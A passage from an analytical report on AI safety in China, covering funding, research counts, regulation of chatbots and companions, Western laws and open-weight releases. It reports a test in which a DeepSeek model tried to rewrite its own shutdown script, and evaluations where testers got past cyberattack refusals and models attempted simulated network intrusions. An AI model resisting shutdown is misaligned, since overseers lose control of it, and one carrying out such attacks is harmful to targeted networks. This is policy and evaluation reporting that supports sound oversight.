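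Foreign donors face a separate law, also from 2016. A foreign non-profit must either register an office in China or carry out temporary projects through a Chinese partner, with the money going through the partner's bank account. Public security authorities oversee the system. Corvino cites research by Shawn Shieh of the British charity ODI, who found that many Chinese non-profits had received 80 to 90 percent of their funding from abroad, but in the years after the law came to get a similar share from domestic sources. So a Californian foundation can't solve the problem just by giving more money, and Coefficient Giving's search for grantmakers who know China may lead mostly to grants for people who study China from abroad.

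The remaining Chinese money goes mainly to established causes. In 2023, health received 37 percent of donations and education 25 percent. Scientific research received about 10 percent, or roughly $2 billion, but the published figures don't separate out AI safety.

Corvino estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety. Nobody publishes an official total, and the estimate is uncertain. That spending equals 0.04 to 0.11 percent of American charitable giving. If Chinese donors gave the same share to AI safety, they would provide $9 million to $23 million a year. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers the whole West and the donation figures are for 2023. It suggests that most of the gap in dollars comes from the small size of Chinese charity, but that this does not explain why independent groups get almost nothing. The law and donors'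 preference for familiar causes may explain the rest, or Chinese donors may care less about AI risk.

Money and belief are also harder to separate than Corvino implies. Alibaba and Tencent could each afford to hire a hundred safety researchers, and no charity law stops them, so the number they hire depends mainly on their priorities. ByteDance is now setting up a safety department. According to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, the company's research unit, Seed, is recruiting 10 people in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and has said they will get computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. Ten posts are few for a company of ByteDance's size, but it could pay for them as soon as it wanted the work done.

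The Chinese state could also pay for more safety research. It already supports the country's largest safety institutions, though safety is only part of their work. Only a few senior posts carry influence. *AI Safety in China #26* lists the chair and four vice-chairs of TC260's AI safety group, all from state or state-backed bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The Shanghai and Beijing city governments set up AI safety and governance laboratories in 2024, but Concordia AI found no further news of the Shanghai one in its review of that year.

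Corvino's best argument for independent funding is that it can support ideas officials don't yet take seriously. Corvino recalls that in 2019 much of what is now fairly mainstream in AI safety sounded like science fiction, but a young Western researcher could still join a small non-profit and spend years on such an idea. A system that relies on the state favours credentialed people and questions that already have official support.

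### More papers without many more careers

Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown quickly despite the lack of donors. Concordia AI counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, a rise of nearly 60 percent. Comparing single months can mislead, because researchers often post papers around conference deadlines. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives more convincing evidence over a longer period, reporting an average of six papers a month over seven months and nearly 15 a month over the next six.

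For the 2024 report, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints on large models or AI for scientific research, with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. This left out much safety-relevant work on smaller models. It also excluded security topics such as protecting a model's weights from theft, although the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. To find the main research groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three authors on each paper, who usually guide the work. A group qualified if one of its researchers was among those authors on at least three papers.

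This method identified 11 groups in 2024. The 2026 edition lists 28, including 20 at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one paper in ten. If Concordia AI kept the same rule, part of the increase comes from the larger number of papers, because more researchers will reach the three-paper minimum. Earlier, in 2024, the list shrank from 13 groups to 11 because Concordia AI had raised its standard, even though Chinese researchers were publishing more.

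It can also be unclear whether a paper is Chinese or Western. One of the 2024 groups was at Microsoft Research Asia, so an American company paid for some of the research that counts as Chinese. Another belonged to ByteDance, but its safety researchers worked in the United States.

A broader definition of safety gives a much higher total. ETO, a data project at CSET, trained a model to find articles on anything close to AI safety or security. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, 30 percent with authors at American organisations and 12 percent with authors at Chinese ones. That averages 75 Chinese articles a month, in a period when Concordia AI's narrower count was still in single figures. Among the most cited tenth of articles, the American share was 44 percent and the Chinese share 18 percent. These figures exclude work published only in Chinese.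 ETO also found that Chinese authors were less prominent in safety than in AI research generally. However, safety made up only about 2 percent of AI research worldwide, so neither country was devoting much of its AI research to it.

Neither count measures money, jobs or whether a paper made any model safer. A doctoral student who writes three safety papers adds three to the total, whether they stay in the field for life or take a job improving ByteDance's chatbot. Growth at universities is therefore compatible with Corvino's complaint about careers, but it weakens any broader claim that Chinese safety research cannot expand without philanthropists.

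### CnAISDA and its borrowed staff

The Chinese government has backed CnAISDA, but apparently without giving it a budget of its own. In their 2025 study of the network, Singer and colleagues found no separate staff or research teams. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. CnAISDA's address and phone number were at Tsinghua University, and its website appeared to exist only in English. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff.

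AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by the same authors, found no improvement in CnAISDA's staff or budget later in 2025. In October 2026, Corvino still described CnAISDA as a network of people already employed by other institutions.

Fu Ying has been its main public spokesperson. Besides Yao, Xue and Zeng, the leaders named on its website include Zhou Bowen and CAICT's Wei Kai. Singer and colleagues were most surprised that its members include an industrial development centre under the industry ministry, since the centre has little connection with AI. They suggest that the centre may provide administrative support or represent development interests against safety interests.

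CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and, to a lesser extent, advises the government. It launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025 and later held panels in Shanghai, where Chinese and foreign experts discussed the risks of AI agents and how countries could verify each other's compliance. It doesn't test models itself, though CAICT and other members do. CnAISDA could not fund safety research, but a document from its launch included a call for countries to invest more in it.

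The network format is weak evidence that China takes safety less seriously than other countries. Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations. Several Chinese groups seemed to be competing to become the national institute, and a network meant the government didn't have to choose between them. Still, Singer and colleagues think officials supported it largely because they wanted to take part in global discussions, even though the experts involved appear genuinely worried. CnAISDA gives the graduates Corvino met prominent allies, but it doesn't offer them jobs.

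### Selling safety as a service

Without donors, safety work has to either compete with model development for the same budget or earn its own income. Some Chinese firms are trying to sell safety work, and most of their customers come to them because of regulation. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes the paperwork required for the Cyberspace Administration's review of public generative AI services, including a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. There have been over 6,000 filings, including 67 for Alibaba products and algorithms.

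A ChinaTalk reporter posing as a student start-up asked vendors on the shopping site Taobao to handle a generative AI filing. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for a full filing. One vendor promised to write the documents in 15 working days, expected the official review to take about four months, and offered a refund if the filing failed. Alibaba could easily afford this, but a small team could run out of money while waiting. Some local governments subsidize companies that complete a filing, so a few may even profit.

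Other firms sell testing as well as help with paperwork. RealAI attacks models to find weaknesses, monitors them after release, and publishes research that covers loss of control. BotSmart helps with filings and also tests a model's "ideological alignment". Z.ai has used the technology company NetEase to test for dangerous capabilities before release, so at least some of this business addresses severe misuse.

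In the West, Credo AI helps companies document risks and prepare for the EU's AI Act, and Haize Labs tests models for weaknesses. ChinaTalk considers most of the demand for their services voluntary and says it comes from customers worried about lawsuits, reputation or future rules. Chinese firms selling similar services have a more reliable market, because their customers can't launch without passing a content review. But that market is narrower, since customers who have passed the review have little commercial reason to pay for a test of whether their model helps make a pathogen.

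BotSmart forecasts that China's AI safety market will grow from 89 billion yuan in 2024 to 242 billion in 2028. It gives the annual growth rate as 22.3 percent, but those totals imply about 28 percent. ChinaTalk doubts the forecast, partly because start-ups can build on Chinese open models that have already passed review. AI agents could increase demand for deeper testing. A list of blocked words cannot show whether an agent will make an unauthorised payment, so companies that expect punishment for such failures would need testers who can trigger those failures in advance.

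### Western donors and the source of their money

Safety research has far more money in the West than in China, but much of it comes from a few people. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A researcher whose proposal it rejects may have few other places to seek funding. China is more restrictive because the state can also prohibit an organisation, but in both settings a small group decides which unusual ideas receive support.

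Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and careers. Many people in the movement rank extinction risks highly, whereas few AI researchers in the UCL survey put existential risk first. Donors have therefore probably moved safety research further towards extreme risks than the profession would have by itself. This could distort research priorities or correct a tendency to neglect dangers that have not happened yet.

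Dependence on AI companies may become a bigger problem. Corvino predicts that Western philanthropic spending on AI safety will pass $1 billion a year by 2027, once Anthropic and OpenAI have gone public. That would be at least $400 million more than Corvino's estimate of current spending, and much of the increase would come from people whose fortunes depend on the success of frontier AI. A donor who still holds shares would lose money if a grant led to strict limits on new models. Research on better tests or safer training carries no such risk, and might raise the shares' value by making the product more reliable.

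Donors who own shares in AI companies can influence safety research without interfering, because applicants can guess which proposals will be welcome. But some staff joined these companies because they feared AI, and may fund criticism of their former employers. Donors could reduce the conflict of interest by selling their shares before making grants, or by letting people with no stake in the companies choose the grants.

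Companies also do much of the research themselves. In ETO's data through 2023, Google was one of the three largest producers of safety articles, along with Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Company researchers have access to models and computing power that few universities can match, but their employer can decide what they study and publish.

Public money offers some independence from both donors and companies. The British institute's original budget equaled between a ninth and a quarter of Corvino's estimate for all Western philanthropy. But government priorities change. The United States promised $11 million to an international network of safety institutes, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency. Singer and colleagues warned of a funding gap after the Trump administration dismantled most of the agency.

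## How rules changed when industry objected

A government that doesn't pay for safety work can still require companies to do it. When a regulator publishes a draft rule and softens it after objections, the changes are evidence of which safety requirements the government would give up to help its industry grow. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the regulator may have asked for too much at first, expecting to bargain, or dropped a clause because it was badly written.

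### The 2023 measures for generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China released a draft of the country's first rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final measures took effect on 15 August. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) translates the draft, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has the final text.

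| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as public services | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Accuracy | Output "shall be true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to make output more accurate |
| Training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take measures to improve these qualities |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
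| User identity | Users must give their real identity | No such clause |
| Profiling | No profiling of users from what they type | No such clause |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Safety assessment | Every public service | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties | Suspension, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, but no fines beyond those in other laws |
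| Subversion, separatism and similar content | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Some of these concessions gave up very little. Language models make things up, so no developer could have guaranteed true output, and literal enforcement would have shut down every chatbot in China. You Chuanman, a regulation specialist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that a fixed three-month deadline for retraining "could be a daunting challenge". The real-name clause mattered less than it seems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) points out that other rules may still require companies to verify users. The maximum fine was about $15,000, a trivial amount for a company like Baidu.

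The profiling ban was different because companies could have obeyed it. Removing it let them keep some income from advertising and personalised services, but users lost some privacy.

Industry probably influenced the changes to China's generative AI rules. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, write that several changes "appear attributable" to comments from legal experts, companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and research institutes linked to the industry ministry. Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions*, likewise treat the softer accuracy and data clauses as a response to critics. But six other government bodies, including the economic planning and industry ministries, joined the Cyberspace Administration in issuing the final text, and they could have wanted the same changes regardless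 of what companies said.

The regulators also made some requirements stricter. Companies now had to report illegal content to the authorities, and Sun and Zeng think inspectors gained the right to see actual training data and algorithms where the draft had asked only for descriptions.

### The 2026 rules on AI companions

A companion service is a chatbot that imitates a personality and offers continuing emotional support or company. The Cyberspace Administration released draft rules for these services in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other bodies on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July, according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026).

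The final rules cover fewer products than the draft did. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China, 2026) explains that Article 2 of the draft covered humanlike AI in general, whereas the final article covers only "continuous emotional interaction". *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) lists customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research as exclusions, so the rules do not cover an office assistant with a friendly manner.

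The regulators also weakened a clause on suicide. The draft required a human operator to take over when a user expressed an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, according to Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026). Article 13 of the final rules requires "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact, but not a human takeover.

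Companies might have objected because of the staff required. If a hypothetical app has a million users a day and one in a thousand expresses such an intention, operators who spend half an hour on each case need 500 hours a day, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. An automated message with a helpline number costs almost nothing but gives less protection, since a trained person may notice things that the software misses. AI Safety in China had expected the regulators to drop requirements that were hard to meet at scale.

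Older users also seem to have lost a protection. The draft prohibited services that simulate an elderly user's relatives. Latham & Watkins' article-by-article summary of the final rules includes no such ban, only guidance, risk warnings and prompt answers to questions. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, point out that the final rules encourage companion services for the elderly.

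Protection for children mostly became stronger. Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors, and providers must offer modes suited to different age groups. Article 8 prohibits content that might lead minors to copy dangerous behaviour or develop extreme emotions. But the draft required a guardian's consent for every minor, while the final text requires it only for children under 14.

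Penalties also rose. Mayer Brown's account of the draft mentions warnings, correction orders and suspension. The final rules add fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation endangers people's lives or health and has harmful consequences.

This combination makes sense for a government that wants businesses to adopt AI quickly. Work assistants are important to its adoption targets, so a broad rule would have made those targets harder to meet. The strictest rule bans virtual partners for teenagers, which contribute little to productivity or to competition with the United States, and the ban probably answers a worry that many parents have.

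Some Chinese scholars want more precaution. Dong and Wang (2026), writing in Sun Yat-sen University's journal, criticise the final rules for using too simple a standard to identify vulnerable people. Under these rules, a healthy 17-year-old gets special protections that a severely depressed adult does not. Dong and Wang propose considering users' mental condition and testing services for risk in advance.

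New York and California also regulate AI companions. Xin (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compared their laws with the Chinese draft. Xin found that the American laws largely leave the relationship with the companion to the user and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese draft also tried to protect social relationships and values. Yet China's final rules dropped human takeover, a safeguard against suicide and self-harm.

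### How a model gets approved

China's rules have force because officials can examine a public chatbot before its launch. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted each other, and the procedure was still changing. It usually went like this:

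1. The company consults its provincial cyberspace office informally. No rule requires this, but the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions describes it as universal practice.
2. The company files its algorithm, with a description and a self-assessment. Bit Wise calls this stage largely a formality. AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?* estimates that it takes up to 40 working days.
3. For most generative AI products open to the public, a second and much harder filing follows. The company submits a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
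4. The company opens test accounts so that officials, or possibly outside testers working for them, can question the model.
5. If they are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
6. Once they are satisfied, the authorities publish the filing and the company can launch. Officials stay in contact with it afterwards.

The law calls this filing rather than licensing, but scholars disagree about which it is in practice. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say many companies only have to register their assessments. Sheehan found that officials did not accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model's safety. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan's view for public chatbots, because the authorities can keep one off the market. A company can't formally fail, but it can get stuck in repeated testing.

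The national standard for these tests, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), sets numerical limits. A company must reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample contains illegal or unhealthy material. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 listed risks. A model can therefore pass with risks in up to 10 percent of those answers, but the standard defines model output as what the model produces before any other processing, so a company can add filters to catch some of them.

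The standard also limits how cautious a model can be. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or clearly invite illegal content, and answer all others. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, companies prepare at least 500 questions the model should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. A developer can't pass by making a model refuse everything, so the rule protects some of the usefulness that heavy content filtering might destroy.

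These tests reveal little about catastrophic risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that China's requirements mainly address content and ordinary security problems. It recommends that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers commit in advance to safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Chinese officials already get access to models before release, which gives China an advantage. They would need different questions and more technical expertise, but not an entirely new system.

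Comparing drafts with final texts also misses some of industry's influence, because companies that help draft a rule can object to a clause before the public sees it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI helped draft the testing standard, but the list of drafters doesn't show whether any of them wanted it to leave out long-term risks such as deception.

### What registration costs

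By early September 2023, Sun and Zeng report, 11 companies had completed filings and received approval to offer their services. The number has since grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024) counts 302 services by the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 a year later. Digital Policy Alert's later notices add 48 services in January and February 2026 and 72 in March and April, which brings the total to 868. (ChinaTalk's figure of more than 6,000 filings probably includes the simpler algorithm filings.)

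Monthly approvals averaged about 20 in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 30 in the first four months of 2026. Registration evidently hasn't stopped Chinese companies from launching products. An application that uses an already approved model can register with the local authorities instead of going through the full procedure. MLex counted 435 such registrations by the end of 2025.

But the government does not publish unsuccessful applications, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate or an average delay. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had registered. Some of the others may have been waiting for approval, but academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may not have planned to release them publicly.

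Growth in the industry also doesn't show what effect the rules had. China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28 percent more than in the same period of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026). Without registration, the number might have been higher, or it might have been lower if clear rules encouraged people to invest. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst, wrote in April 2024 that the industry was struggling with "cumbersome regulatory obligations" (Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*), but this is an expert's impression, not a measurement.

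One of the vendors that quoted filing fees to ChinaTalk expected the official review to take four months. That delay matters more than the fees because it could seriously hurt a company's business if a rival gets through review sooner.

In the home market, a delay in approval probably harms China less than it harms the company. OpenAI does not accept ChatGPT registrations from mainland China, and the 2023 measures let the authorities block foreign services that break Chinese rules. A delayed Chinese chatbot therefore loses users mainly to other Chinese chatbots. China has more to lose abroad, but a company can reduce that loss by launching overseas while it waits for approval at home. Bit Wise expected some companies to do this, or to sell to businesses instead of the public because the requirements are easier to meet. Comparing a product's launch dates at home and abroad would roughly measure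 the delay, provided the company wanted to launch in both places at once.

### The argument over a general AI law

China regulates AI through separate measures, and its legal scholars disagree about whether to replace them with one national law. The State Council announced plans for such a law in 2023, but Concordia AI noted that the legislature's later plans were vaguer and no longer treated it as urgent.

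Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants China to pass an AI law soon. Zhou argues that current regulation is fragmented, poorly coordinated and weakly enforced, and rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. Zhou also thinks a law would give China more influence over international rules.

Some people in industry support a general law for a different reason. In an article in *Science*, Zhou, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan and co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek argued for harmonising and simplifying the existing rules, possibly through a single law. AI Safety in China reports that they praised China's exemptions for research and open-source models as friendly to innovation, but wanted a more cautious approach to frontier models. A general law could therefore reduce paperwork for most companies while adding duties for the few that develop frontier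 models.

A group at Nanjing University prefers a short "basic law" that leaves most details to later regulations. Its April 2026 proposal has 13 pages, compared with about 30 for each of the two earlier scholarly drafts. The proposal's lead author, Chen Kun, has also argued for separate laws on risk, innovation and public-sector use. Two articles in state media, also in April 2026, opposed a unified or systematic AI law as too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

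Flexibility is a strong argument for using measures instead of a national law while regulators are still learning what to regulate. But officials can also relax measures more easily, and companies can't be sure which clauses will survive the next revision. Rules can also be simplified without a general law. Duan and colleagues explain that under the ethics review rules of April 2026, a project can skip an additional expert review if another approval already covers ethics.

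### California's two bills

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. Both bills dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models, but they placed very different restrictions on companies.

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature had already weakened it, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, by removing a proposed regulatory agency and limiting the state's power to sue before harm occurred.

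Newsom argued in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He also worried about holding back innovation. His objection to singling out the largest models could justify a wider law as easily as a weaker one, but California chose a law that was weaker in important respects.

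SB 53 kept the requirements to write and publish a safety plan and to report incidents, along with protection for employees who raise concerns. It dropped the compulsory shutdown capability, the yearly audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. A large developer must follow its own plan, but it can change the plan if it publishes its reasons. The companies' recent revisions of their safety policies therefore matter more, because loosening a policy can also loosen the company's legal duty.

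The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The imaginary company in the first section, which earned $20 million a month from its model, would make that in a day and a half. A three-month delay would cost it $60 million in revenue, so the fine alone would give it little reason to wait.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires safety plans and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Zhang and colleagues write that a presidential order of December 2025 generally can't override state laws like SB 53 without an act of Congress.

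OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing more capable models throughout 2026, so publishing safety plans hasn't prevented rapid progress. This is unsurprising, since both companies already published such plans voluntarily. The opponents' predictions about SB 1047 remain untested, because this progress happened without that bill's ban on dangerous releases, which could have stopped a product.

### The European timetable

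The EU adopted strict rules and then looked for ways to postpone them. The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Most rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, were due to apply in August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were due a year later, in August 2027.

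In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until the necessary technical standards were ready. The rules would take effect by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for regulated products, delays of up to 16 and 12 months. The Commission presented the proposal as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive. Parliament and the member states had to approve any change.

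A practical reason to wait was that, without agreed standards, a company might pay for testing and then learn that it had tested the wrong things. Small companies would have the most trouble, because they can't easily afford lawyers to interpret a general requirement. But the people these systems assess would wait longer for protection from errors and discrimination.

The proposal did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model developers, including those covering loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues note that the code of practice that helps companies meet these duties gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The EU was more willing to delay protections against everyday harms than protections against catastrophes. Few frontier developers are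 European, so the rules on catastrophes cost European industry relatively little, whereas the rules on everyday harms affect companies throughout the EU that use AI in hiring or lending.

### Which protections gave way

China most readily dropped protections for adult users, including the profiling ban and the requirement that a human take over when a user is suicidal. It kept political content controls and the power to stop a public chatbot before launch. California dropped its proposed power to stop a dangerous release but kept disclosure requirements. China therefore has the stronger legal tool for delaying a public release, though its tests largely concern content. California's law covers catastrophes but lets the company decide whether to release.

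Chinese leaders often describe safety as a condition of development. Their regulators have treated political control that way, and never offered to trade it for growth in either set of rules. They were more willing to weigh the other protections against growth, much as Newsom and the European Commission did. Severe risks from frontier models hardly came up in the Chinese bargaining, because neither draft required companies to test for them.

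## Releasing model weights openly

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own computers. Chinese regulators can keep an unapproved chatbot off the domestic market, but nobody can recall published weights. Chinese companies still publish many of their strongest models, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. Few decisions create as direct a conflict between innovation and safety, because open release spreads the technology quickly but leaves developers unable to withdraw a model that proves unsafe.

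### Why Chinese companies give models away

A company that publishes its weights lets competitors sell access to its model. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites an estimate of about $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model, a cost that most American developers try to recover by charging users.

One reason to give up some of that income is a shortage of computers. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let companies with more computers serve the customers Moonshot was turning away. Moonshot has also sought a share of those companies' revenue, so open release doesn't require giving up all income.

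Outside developers also improve open models and adapt them to weaker hardware, which helps companies that US export controls cut off from the best chips. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) quotes the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, who thinks this help is particularly useful to a company trying to catch up with an established rival.

Chinese companies also release model weights to attract foreign customers. According to the Asia Society, text chatbots earn little in China, and demand from abroad has become the main source of growth. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that users chose DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because the models were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, if not always the best. A business can also run an open model on its own machines without sending its data to China.

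The Chinese state benefits from open release even when the developer earns nothing. About 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face are now built on a Chinese model, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that countries that compete with China also build on its models. Rakuten used DeepSeek's V3 to build Japan's largest model, partly with Japanese government money, and Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open release helps Chinese chipmakers and spreads Chinese technical standards in developing countries.

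Laboratory leaders told the Asia Society that they published weights mainly for commercial reasons, and the national benefits don't show that the government ordered them to. Alibaba's record supports the leaders' account, because it kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 for paying customers and then published the weights of Qwen 3.8. Alibaba has a large cloud business and can serve more users itself than a start-up can. DeepSeek fits less well because it is partly state-owned and has no conventional business model.

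Competition has also pushed an American company toward open release. *Flooding the AI Frontier*, by the blogger bturtel, reports that OpenAI admitted Chinese open models were part of its motive for releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. But OpenAI kept its most powerful models closed, so it could still charge customers for them and monitor how people used its most dangerous systems. Chinese start-ups that publish their best models give up both advantages.

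### Safeguards that don't travel with the weights

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users, repair weaknesses and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The published weights still reflect any training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have them can often undo that training easily. Transformer cites the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a precedent. After its release, it was found to be capable of producing sexual images of children, and copies still circulate even though its distributors withdrew it.

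In a November 2026 test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without the provider's safeguards and in 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The difference suggests that external filters can matter considerably, but someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those safeguards.

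DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some cyberattack tasks, but the British testers got past these refusals without much effort. A developer could fix such a weakness for every user of a hosted model, but because V4-Pro's weights are openly available, DeepSeek can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

Open models still trail closed ones in hacking ability. UK AISI found that V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to repair their systems before attackers get models with similar abilities and no safeguards.

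At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, although V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack.

Kimi K3 was stronger. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A real network would probably be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In another test, the strongest models gained the ability to run any code on the target in about half of 41 tasks, but K3 never did. K3's safeguards did not stop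 it from attempting any of this work.

### Supporters and critics in each country

American opponents of open release include Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, urged the Trump administration not to restrict Chinese open models, arguing that a ban would weaken competition and leave users dependent on a few suppliers. Both sides have money at stake, since OpenAI sells access to closed models, while Microsoft and Nvidia sell the cloud services and chips that people need to run open ones.

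Not all Western safety researchers want open release to stop. UK AISI uses open weights for research that isn't possible with closed models. European researchers writing in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* want developers to invest more in safeguards that survive release, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model. They acknowledge the criticism that current methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to reverse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding case by case and publishing weights only when credible evidence shows that the developer can reduce the risks effectively.

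In China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has been among the firmest supporters of openness. He told investors in July 2026 that open source was an unshakeable principle, even for the most powerful models, according to second-hand accounts in Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* Other Chinese experts are more cautious, including the legal scholars and co-authors from companies who argued in *Science* for more care with frontier models.

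Chinese government bodies also differ in emphasis. The planning ministry has linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, and China's standards body is drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. The Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may adopt "tiered governance", with stricter treatment for riskier models. That approach is similar to what *Beyond the Binary* recommends and very different from both Ball's position and Liang's in July.

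### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot responded to the loss of external safeguards by limiting the dangerous knowledge its next model learned. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, the company found that cyberattack material had got into two stages of training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* identifies them as mid-training, in which a model continues learning from large collections of data, and reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the material from both. Anyone who wanted to restore those skills would have to teach them to the model, which is harder than getting it to use skills it already has.

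Moonshot then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions. The unfiltered version scored 90.5 percent on an internal test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, compared with 81.0 percent for K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) gives 33 percent for the predecessor.

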